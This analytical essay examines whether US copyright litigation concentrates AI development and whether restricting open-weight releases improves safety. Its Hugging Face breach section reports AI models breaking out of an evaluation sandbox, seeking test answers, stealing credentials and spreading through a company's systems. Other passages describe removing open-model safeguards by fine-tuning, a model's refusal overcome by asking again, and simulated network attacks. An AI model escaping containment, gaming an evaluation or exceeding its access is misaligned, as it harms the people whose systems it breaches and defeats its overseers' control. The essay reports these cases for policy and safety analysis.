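Statutory damages depend on how many works a developer infringed, not on how much it earns, so a start-up could owe as much as Meta for the same 50 novels. Many defenders of open release therefore expect copyright suits to concentrate AI in a few rich companies, because everyone else will stop publishing models. Studies of music and cloud computing give this view some support. The evidence from AI is weaker, partly because rights holders have mostly sued companies that can afford a lawsuit.

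### Costs that don't shrink with the company

A developer pays most of its copyright costs once, no matter how many people use its model, so these costs favor developers that can spread them over more revenue.

In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years, with half going to the author. At that price, licensing the roughly 196,640 pirated books in The Pile would cost about $980 million. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites estimates that paying everyone who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars even at low wages. Brittain (2025) reported that two authors suing Salesforce quote its chief executive, Marc Benioff, as saying that paying creators would be "very easy to do". It would probably be easy for Salesforce, which had revenue of about $38 billion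 in its 2025 fiscal year.

Licensing also requires finding copyright owners and negotiating with them. OpenAI has signed deals with nearly twenty media groups, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and a newspaper has more reason to negotiate with OpenAI than with a university because OpenAI can pay more.

Large companies can also absorb settlements that would bankrupt a start-up. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the same month that it announced $13 billion in new investment. At Anthropic's rate of about $3,000 a book, a start-up with $20 million would run out of money after fewer than 7,000 books. Even winning is expensive. Kadrey's case against Meta took two years to reach a ruling on fair use, and both sides used expert witnesses.

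OpenAI is fighting its case hard, so it presumably expects to gain more from free training data than from the barrier these costs would create for its rivals. People who worry about corporate power disagree about which side to take. Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, filed a brief supporting OpenAI, while Hendrix lists the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, among the publishers' supporters.

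### Music start-ups after Napster

The best-known evidence that copyright suits discourage new companies comes from the aftermath of the 2001 *Napster* ruling. For a 2012 article, the law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 people, including technology founders and executives, venture capitalists and record-company executives. According to Picker (2013), the main finding was that founders and their investors cut back on new music products because of the litigation. Geist (2012), in *Copyright and Innovation*, lists the five losses that Carrier blamed on the case: innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and "magic".

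The quotations are reliable. Carrier (2013) sent all 31 people every quotation he planned to use, and 28 confirmed them or suggested small corrections. The law review checked the other three people's words against the recordings.

The interviewees' beliefs about the cause are less reliable. They were looking back about a decade, some had lost money or companies, and Carrier had no comparison group of start-ups that the ruling didn't affect. Venture investment in general also fell by almost 90 percent between 2000 and 2002, when the dot-com boom collapsed, so many music start-ups would have lost their funding regardless of what the record labels did. A mostly admiring review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, adds that skeptics could point to products that appeared anyway, such as SlingBox, which let people watch their home television over the internet.

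Record labels sued Napster's investors, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for a total that one estimate put at nine figures. Anyone deciding whether to fund another file-sharing company could then see that they risked losing more than their investment.

The licensed music market that followed gives the concentration argument mixed support. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 with songs from all five major labels, which few start-ups could have arranged. But Spotify was a start-up, and it got its licenses partly by giving the labels shares in the company.

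### Cloud investment after Cablevision

In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) studied a ruling that lowered the legal risk for technology companies. Cablevision, a cable company, wanted to let customers record television programs on its servers instead of on a box at home. Studios and networks sued, and in 2007 a district judge ruled for them without a trial. In August 2008 the New York appeals court reversed that decision, in the ruling that also excused copies held in a buffer for about a second. Investors had worried that the studios would sue any company that stored customers' files, and the reversal made that look less likely.

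Josh Lerner and Greg Rafert collected data on venture investments in 243 cloud-computing companies and compared the United States with the European Union, where the ruling had no force. They used the change in Europe to estimate what would have happened in America without the ruling, a method called difference-in-differences. Average investment in American cloud companies rose 41 percent, from $131.0 million a quarter before the ruling to $184.7 million after it. In the EU it rose 27 percent, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million.

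The main models measure cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology. That share rose 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU, equivalent to an estimated $730 million of extra investment over two and a half years. Other versions of the model give figures up to about $1.3 billion.

All of these estimates exceed the actual increase of about $540 million over the ten quarters, so they imply that American investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is possible during a financial crisis, but the conclusion depends on a European comparison group that received only a few million dollars a quarter.

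Some of the other checks are more convincing. Investment rose in companies that rent out storage and computing power, where customers might keep copyrighted files, but did not rise significantly in companies that sell ready-made software over the internet. It also rose more in the three states where the ruling was binding, and internet companies in general saw no such increase. A technology boom alone would not easily produce this pattern.

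The paper's European half is much weaker. Lerner and Rafert conclude that French and German rulings against online video recorders reduced investment there relative to the rest of the EU. But French cloud companies in their data received no venture money in the three years before the French ruling and $0.45 million a quarter afterwards. German companies received none before the first German ruling or for two and a half years after it.

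The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby that has now filed a brief supporting OpenAI, helped pay for the study. This is a reason to prefer the lower estimates, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The study also measures money invested in start-ups rather than how many companies control a market, and universities and nonprofits don't raise venture capital. It is relevant to AI because investors responded to a copyright ruling within a couple of years, and the investors Lerner and Rafert spoke to thought licensing was too expensive for start-ups. But investors have put record sums into AI companies since 2023, while more than a hundred copyright suits were pending.

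### Publishers of weights in court

Rights holders have sued many of the American companies that have published open models. The table shows six of them.

| Company | Open model | Plaintiffs | Alleged copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | Andersen and other artists, Getty Images | Images from the web |
| Meta | Llama | Kadrey and many others | Pirated books |
| NVIDIA | Megatron | Nazemian and others | Books in The Pile |
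| Databricks | MPT | O'Nan, Makkai and others | Pirated books |
| Apple | OpenELM | Hendrix, Roberson and others | Pirated books in RedPajama |
| Salesforce | XGen | Tanzer, Gilmore and others | Books in RedPajama and The Pile |

RedPajama is a public dataset that imitates the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. Databricks acquired MPT by buying the start-up that trained it. Publishing a few small research models was enough to get Apple and Salesforce sued, though open models are not a main part of either company's business.

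*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, also lists smaller companies that have published weights, such as Together, Cerebras and Snowflake. Stanford is the only university on the map. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stanford and has also sued Google, Midjourney and Stability AI.

Closed developers attract at least as many suits as those that publish weights. By a rough count of the August 2026 map, about 20 cases name OpenAI, 13 name Anthropic and 16 name Meta. Several of Meta's have little to do with Llama's weights, including one by a company that makes pornographic films. Plaintiffs often don't distinguish between the two kinds of developer. In March 2026 the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and NVIDIA in a single complaint, according to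 Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Publishers and authors have since filed three more suits over Grok, xAI's model, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

The organizations of most concern in the concentration argument are largely missing from the list. Authors led by the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee named EleutherAI, the nonprofit that built The Pile, in a 2023 suit but later dropped it. The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that publishes the OLMo models, doesn't appear. The likely reason is that lawyers who work for a share of the award don't sue organizations that can't pay one. This is somewhat reassuring for universities, but their lawyers may not want to rely on it.

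### What happens to developers who name their data

A plaintiff who suspects that a company trained on her book needs some evidence before she can sue. Open developers have sometimes supplied it themselves. The complaint against Apple relied on Apple's statement that it had used RedPajama, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) explains. Until April 2024, the website hosting RedPajama had said that the dataset included Books3, a collection of pirated books.

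When Salesforce launched XGen in June 2023, its engineers linked to RedPajama and The Pile. By September the company had removed the links and described the data only as "natural language data" from "publicly available sources", according to *Authors Sue Salesforce for Using Pirated Books to Train AI Models*. This account comes from the authors suing Salesforce, who haven't shown that lawyers ordered the change. If they are right, removing the links didn't prevent a lawsuit, because they sued two years later and cited the original description.

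EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* provides more direct, though secondhand, evidence that the suits discourage disclosure. It reports that researchers at some companies had blamed lawsuits for their inability to publish research on training data.

The trend is easier to document than its cause. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 kinds of information about training, such as where the data came from and how the developer processed it. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first LLaMA, but not in any of the later reports Islam and Zaman examined.

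Two other families make it harder to blame American courts for this. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 although no suit on the map names it. OLMo's rose from 15 to 17 and stayed there, although its developer, the Allen Institute, is American and fully exposed to American law. Competition is an obvious alternative explanation, since a company that describes its data also helps its rivals.

Secrecy about training data hasn't kept OpenAI out of court, but it does make a suit more expensive to start. Developers who describe their data fully therefore take on more legal risk than those who keep it secret. Universities often publish models so that others can study how training works, and leaving out the data description defeats much of that purpose.

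### A private model and a closed start-up

Large companies have rarely, if ever, said that they withheld weights because of copyright. Kadrey sued Meta in July 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 less than two weeks later. It released Llama 3 and Llama 4 while the case was pending. In 2024 Meta kept some Llama models out of the European Union, but the dispute there was mainly about privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

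Li (2026) kept a model private because it is legally unsettled whether weights trained on articles without permissive licenses can carry an open license. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li fine-tuned a small Qwen model to classify reports of medical trials by whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Only 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles had licenses that allowed commercial use and adaptation without further conditions. Li trained one model on all the articles and another on only those 1,431, then published only the second.

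The private model scored 0.940 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and the published model scored 0.925, although the published one could read longer passages. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for lower legal risk. But the underlying model is Qwen, whose training data Alibaba hasn't fully disclosed, so Li removed the risk only from the part Li added.

Ross Intelligence is the best example of a lawsuit closing a company. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and Ross announced that December that it would shut down at the end of January 2021. Its founders said the suit had made it impossible to raise more money. The trial judge first ruled on fair use in 2023 and the appeals court didn't rule until 2026, years after Ross had closed.

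Many start-ups fail for reasons other than lawsuits, and founders would rather blame a suit than their product. Ross had also copied from the company it wanted to replace, which most publishers of weights don't do. Still, its experience fits the accounts of Carrier's interviewees, who described suits frightening investors long before any judgment. Lawsuits don't always have this effect. Stability AI was also a start-up when artists and Getty sued it in early 2023, and it has kept publishing models.

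### Training only on text that anyone may use

A developer could avoid most of the risk by training on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. To test how well that works, Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, court opinions, open-source code and old books. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

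The smaller run beat models of the same size and training budget, including the first LLaMA, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did best on coding and academic knowledge and worst on everyday common sense, such as how to do household tasks. Text that teaches this comes largely from blogs, hobby sites and tutorials, few of which have open licenses. The larger run was competitive with Llama 2.

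Kandpal and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in their training data, which isolates the effect of text quality. Models trained on the Common Pile did better on every benchmark than models trained on three earlier open-license collections, but worse on most than models trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages.

Quantity is the bigger problem. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which outperformed both Comma models on most tests, on 36 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, the whole Common Pile is roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering. Comma's developers repeated some sources as many as 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens of training. Harvard's library has released nearly a million public-domain books, but they add only about 240 billion tokens. Comma was also competing with models from 2023 and early 2024, so it shows that a careful nonprofit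 can publish a respectable small model, but not that anyone can build a leading one from open text.

Open licenses don't remove every legal doubt. People often repost copyrighted work under a license they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". Many licenses also require credit to the author, and nobody can reliably say which authors contributed to a given model answer. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch dataset whose developers also excluded share-alike text, such as Wikipedia's, which others may adapt only if they release the result on the same terms. They reasoned that a model might count as an adaptation. American judges have mostly rejected that theory, so the exclusion may be more cautious than the law requires.

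Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center published in September 2025, follows a looser rule. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of public data, mostly from the web, but removed text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text was collected before the site opted out. They also changed the training method to reduce memorization. They compared the 70-billion-parameter version to Llama 3, which was then more than a year old. Much of the remaining web text is under copyright, so Apertus would still depend on fair use in the United States.

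*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that a commercially licensed news archive made up 1.3 percent of the effective tokens in the first training phase of Soofi S, a model built in Germany. The developers publish the weights and an exact account of the training mixture, but not the archive. A small project can evidently license some of its data, though most of the rest is openly available, which does not mean it is openly licensed.

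### Computing power and cheaper licenses

For companies trying to build the strongest models, computing probably costs more than copyright. Stanford's 2024 *AI Index* estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra used $191 million worth of computing. Stability AI expected to spend about $99 million on computing in 2023 and take in about $11 million, according to an internal forecast that *Forbes* obtained. The lawsuits against it must have made its finances worse, but a gap that large would have put it in trouble anyway.

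The comparison changes for models that cost less to train. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million. Licensing the books in The Pile at HarperCollins's price would cost about 175 times as much. Fine-tuning an existing model, as Li did, takes hardly any computing power, so for the thousands of people who publish such models, legal risk may well be a larger obstacle than computing cost.

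Collective licensing could reduce the cost. A society like GEMA offers one license for a whole repertoire, so developers don't have to find each songwriter. The price can also depend on revenue. In 2024 GEMA proposed that AI companies pay 30 percent of their net income from generating music, which would be a lot of money for Suno but might be almost nothing for a university that gives its model away. Rights holders would probably want a minimum fee, and they would have to accept that people will copy the weights forever. No collective license on such terms covers books in the United States, though the White House has suggested letting rights holders bargain together. If Congress agrees, the terms for developers without revenue will matter more to open models than the percentage charged on income.

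### Chinese publishers

The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American rulings have limited reach over them. This challenges the argument so far, which assumes that only companies able to pay would be left publishing weights. The August map includes cases against ByteDance, Kunlun Tech and MiniMax (over its video service), but none against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

A ruling that made publishing weights too risky in the United States would reduce the number of American publishers, but not necessarily the number of open models. American start-ups and universities would build on Chinese models even more than they do now, as Li did with Qwen. A few companies in Hangzhou and Beijing would then decide which open models exist and what goes into them. American developers of closed models would face fewer open competitors at home but the same ones abroad.

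Those companies still face some legal risk in China. In 2024 a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable because its users had trained and shared small add-on models that generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. But the court awarded the rights holder only 30,000 yuan (about $4,000), which is unlikely to change what Alibaba publishes.

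## Whether copyright limits on release make AI safer

A ruling that discouraged companies from publishing weights would make AI safer only if it kept dangerous models from people who would misuse them, and if that benefit outweighed what researchers and defenders lost. Copyright law isn't designed to do either, so any safety benefit would be a coincidence. The benefit could still be useful, because the best open models have become very good at hacking.

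### What attackers and defenders get from open weights

The main safety argument against publishing weights is that nobody can undo it, so a developer that learns people are writing malware with its open model can't cut them off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attackers can defeat an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, deleting its filtering code or undoing its safety training. They can also study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Most users lack the skill or motive to do this, so the report's main concern is a small number of determined attackers.

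The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much those few would gain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got DeepSeek's V4-Pro to do a task it had refused by asking again a few times.

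AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new networks with stronger defenses, K3's successor had caught up with a closed Anthropic model from June.

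These are simulations, and nobody was defending the network in the K3 test. An attacker may also be able to trick a closed model into giving similar help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. NTIA reached roughly the same conclusion in 2024, but open models can do much more now, so the answer matters more.

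One safety argument for open weights is that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires direct access to them. The copyright evidence also depended on access, since Cooper and colleagues could measure what Llama had memorized only because Meta had published it. Organizations can also run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and no provider can change it or switch it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access would make people more dependent on a few providers and make it harder to see what people do with AI.

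### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face found a swarm of AI agents inside its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what they had done, the company wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So it ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

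Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model was behind the attack. Later that month, Reed Smith attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had been evaluating them with reduced cyber safeguards when they broke out of the research environment to look for the test's answers in Hugging Face's database. The attack therefore came from closed models, and an open model helped investigate it.

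One case can show that defenders sometimes need a capable model under their own control, but not how often they do or whether they gain more from such models than attackers do. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking when AISI tested it in the summer, and an attacker would value the lack of restrictions as much as Hugging Face did. Closed providers could also fix this problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer requests. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

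An American ruling against publishing weights wouldn't have stopped Zhipu from making GLM-5.2 or a criminal from downloading it. It would have affected law-abiding users most. Hugging Face's lawyers, for example, would have had a reason to object to running the model, since a company that downloads an infringing model makes an infringing copy.

### Four models compared

If copyright exposure rose with danger, suits would at least discourage the right releases. The table compares four imaginary open models.

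| Model | Likely copyright exposure | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Small fiction model that recites novels | High for its size | Very low |
| Strong coding model trained on licensed and synthetic data | Low | High |
| Biology model trained on open-access papers | Low | Low to very high, depending on its abilities |
| Large general model trained on books and the web | High | Moderate to high |

The fiction model is the easiest target for a plaintiff, who could download it, extract her chapters and show them to a judge. Infringing the copyright in fifty registered novels could cost the developer millions of dollars. The worst anyone could do with the model is pirate the novels, which is easier to do without it.

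The coding model's developer has permission to use the human-written code in its training data and generated the rest. Some copyright risk remains, since the model that wrote the synthetic data may have copied something it had memorized, but a plaintiff would find little to extract. Yet this is the kind of model AISI worries about. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is also good at finding bugs to exploit, whoever owned the code it learned from.

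Open-access licenses usually let anyone copy a paper if they credit the authors, though some forbid commercial use. A suit over the biology model would therefore probably be about missing credit or a noncommercial clause. Yet that model could be much more dangerous. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the Bengio report, says that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent are fully open, or about one in seven of the best tools. Only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Many such tools learn from genetic and protein sequences instead of papers, so authors would have even less to sue over.

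Only the large general model scores high on both copyright exposure and danger, so it is the best argument that copyright tracks danger. Larger models tend to memorize more text and are usually more capable, so a rule that discouraged memorization might discourage some powerful releases. But memorization and capability are only loosely related. Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than Chinese models of about the same size, yet by late 2026 it is a weak model that no attacker would choose. A developer could also reduce its legal exposure by removing duplicate texts and famous novels from the training data, without affecting the model's hacking ability.

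A rule designed for safety would sort the four models differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a model's openness depending on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under this scheme, the fiction model could be released immediately, but the developer of the coding model would have to show that publishing it was acceptable.

### Filtering for safety and filtering for copyright

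A developer can remove documents from its training data because they are dangerous or because it has no right to use them. EleutherAI has been involved in research on both. It published the Common Pile with its partners in June 2025. Two months later, some of its researchers and colleagues at AISI and Oxford published a study of the effects of removing text related to biological weapons.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in how their training data was filtered. They drew a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a short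 final phase. In a looser version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only about 5 percent there. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

The researchers tested the models with harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test that didn't show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

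The more important finding for open weights is that the filtered models resisted attack. The researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering therefore gives an open developer protection that remains after strangers start modifying the model, which refusals and output filters can't provide.

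The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so somebody who found the right papers could get help with them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this person could also read the papers without a model's help. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, blocked this kind of help until the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model, and then every defense failed. The models were also small, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

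Moonshot tried something similar on a far stronger model and got a much weaker result. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed its model's hacking ability rising during training and traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in the later practice tasks. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To test the effect, it gave the model three attempts to take control of software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and provided the source code and a hint.

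| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal canceled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Even after the cuts, the released version matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cuts did at least put K3.1 Pro below a rival that anyone could already use.

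The two results probably differ for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 already knew, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Second, the biology test measured facts, while Moonshot's measured a skill. A model can't easily reconstruct an obscure finding about a virus if it never read it, but it can learn most of what hacking requires by becoming a very good programmer.

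Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to let hackers do more than they already can, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That threshold is debatable, but it is based on how dangerous a release would be.

Copyright filtering would remove different documents than safety filtering. The Common Pile includes open-source code and research papers, some of them biomedical, but leaves out most novels and blogs. A safety filter would keep the novels and remove some of the virology. The Comma models, which Kandpal and colleagues trained on the Common Pile, were better at coding than at everyday common sense, so training on openly licensed text may weaken a model's most harmless abilities first. They also performed about as well overall as Llama 1 and 2 models trained with similar amounts of compute, so copyright filtering won't reliably make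 models weaker either.

A developer that checks every document's license could also screen for dangerous material on the same pass. The biology study suggests that this screening would take little compute, but a copyright judgment wouldn't require it.

### Fewer releases from some developers, more from others

Legal risk might lead developers within a court's reach to publish less, although there is little direct evidence that it has. If the smallest developers published less, safety would probably lose more than it gained. Universities and nonprofits publish models that are weak by 2026 standards but unusually useful to study, often with the training data attached. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could test what filtering does.

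The effect of stopping a large American company from publishing a model is harder to judge. Attackers can't modify a strong model that stays private. But large American companies have some practice at testing models before release. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as harmful as possible before publishing them in 2025, to see how bad the result would be. And as long as Chinese developers publish models at least as strong, attackers lose very little when an American company doesn't publish its own.

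American companies could easily shift toward publishers outside the court's reach, because some already use their models. The coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 agent with help from Kimi, and DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used an older Kimi model to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. These choices are evidence that customers would have somewhere to go, but nothing yet suggests that copyright lawsuits influenced them.

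If the shift did happen, it would probably make the average open model less safe. K3's safeguards didn't stop AISI and CAISI from using it to attack their test network, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a separate evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind on safety. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro show that Chinese developers can respond to safety concerns, but American courts played no part in those cuts. A national copyright ruling is also poorly suited to preventing misuse of open models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

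### Less disclosure from developers, more from courts

Kandpal and colleagues think that lawsuits have hardly changed where companies get their data but have "drastically decreased" what companies say about it. If so, the lawsuits have been bad for safety, because outsiders now know less about much the same data. EleutherAI, which contributed to the paper, was itself a defendant for a while, so it has direct experience of the problem but isn't neutral.

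The best measurements don't show that lawsuits caused companies to disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Meta's score halved. But the 2025 edition used new questions and added companies, so part of the drop comes from the change in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies already scored poorly on training data in 2023, when there were far fewer lawsuits.

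Differences between companies also weaken the case that lawsuits explain secrecy. IBM publishes open models and can be sued in American courts, yet it scored 95. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30, though only Meta has been sued regularly. Moonshot didn't disclose K3's training data either, and no suit on the August map names it. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Lawsuits are probably one of several reasons for secrecy.

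Even a modest effect has a drawback for safety research, because researchers sometimes publish the details that plaintiffs need. Authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 quoted a December 2021 paper in which the company said that most of a dataset came from The Pile and that 32 percent of it was "internet books", according to *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*. The paper was about aligning language models with human values. The Pile had been a common resource for comparing models until rights holders' complaints forced it offline, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*. Their complaint about its pirated books was fair, but researchers also lost the rest of the collection.

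Secrecy also makes safety filtering hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. Moonshot has since published a before-and-after score, but outsiders still can't inspect the data.

Lawsuits themselves lead to some disclosure, because American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before trial. This effect has the strongest evidence, since such disclosures have already happened. Kadrey's suit revealed Meta's messages about pirated books, and lawyers for the *New York Times* have searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided.

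But most of these documents don't help assess a model's safety. Plaintiffs are entitled to evidence about copying, so they may learn whether a company downloaded Library Genesis but not whether it trained on papers about making viruses more contagious. Judges often seal what the parties exchange, so the public sees only what appears in open filings, sometimes years after the model's release. A settlement usually ends the process, as it did for Anthropic before a trial on damages. Courts can also seldom force a company in Beijing to hand over anything, so the developers of the most capable open models are the least likely to have to disclose their files.

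## What the precedents predict, and who could publish under each outcome

A judge deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights would probably work through four questions in order. Was training on the plaintiff's work fair use? If so, do the weights contain a copy of it? If they do, does fair use or another defense excuse publishing them? And if the publisher isn't liable for a copy, is it liable for what users do with the model? The judge can stop as soon as an answer makes the publisher liable, and where she stops determines what other developers can safely release.

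### Four release rules

If courts decide that training on unlicensed works is not fair use, only developers with licensed or open data could safely publish a model. Comma's developers could keep publishing, and Meta could presumably buy enough licenses to keep releasing Llama. The Swiss universities behind Apertus would risk liability in the United States because they trained it on copyrighted web pages. Closed developers would need licenses too, but they could pass the cost on to their subscribers.

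Universities might get better treatment than companies. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a Houston Law Review article, traces training on huge mixed datasets back to university researchers and recommends that judges ask whether training at universities has a fair use purpose. Even if it does, a university that published its weights would have to explain why companies should be able to download them and sell services built on them.

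This rule would also have a large gap. An American start-up that downloads Qwen hasn't trained on anybody's novel, and an American court normally can't rule on copying that Alibaba did in Hangzhou. Unless Qwen's weights contain the novel, the start-up could fine-tune Qwen and publish the result, even though a competitor that had trained its own model on the same books in California couldn't publish that model.

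Suppose instead that training is fair use, but the weights contain a copy of a novel and nothing excuses publishing that copy. Developers would then, in practice, have to test their models for memorized works before release. The law wouldn't require a test, and a developer whose careful test missed a book would still be liable, though a judge might award lower damages.

Meta could afford the tests, but it would have to take down Llama 3.1 70B. Most universities could not test a large model thoroughly, so they might build on one that a richer company had already tested, though they would need to test it again after fine-tuning.

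If the publisher isn't liable for a copy, it could still be liable for its users' infringement. Since *Cox*, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for an internet provider, that risk is small unless the publisher promotes a model for copying or builds it for little else. A hobbyist who released a fine-tuned model that recites one novelist's chapters could still lose. Everyone else, including Meta, Alibaba and the universities, would generally be free to publish. They would still have to get their books lawfully. Anthropic won on the question of training but then paid $1.5 billion over pirated files.

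### A hypothetical calculation

Nobody has the data to estimate how courts will answer these questions, so the following inputs are invented. They are useful only for seeing how the answers combine and which ones matter most.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that courts find training on unlicensed works unfair. If they don't, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the weights contain the plaintiff's work and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that nothing excuses publishing it. The publisher then has a 14 percent chance (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4) of losing over the copy in the weights. In the remaining 56 percent of cases, a 5 percent chance of secondary liability comes to about 3 percent overall, which leaves a 53 percent chance that the publisher escapes liability.

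The table shows what happens after halving each input in turn.

| Input changed | Training unfair | Liable for the copy in the weights | Liable for users | Not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 14% | 3% | 53% |
| Training unfair: 30% to 15% | 15% | 17% | 3% | 65% |
| Weights hold a copy: 50% to 25% | 30% | 7% | 3% | 60% |
| Publication not excused: 40% to 20% | 30% | 7% | 3% | 60% |
| Secondary liability: 5% to 2.5% | 30% | 14% | 1% | 55% |

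The training question matters most. Halving its input adds about 11 percentage points to the publisher's chance of escaping liability, but also makes the publisher slightly more likely to lose over the weights, because more cases reach the weights question. Halving the secondary-liability figure has the smallest effect, adding just over one point to the chance of escaping liability.

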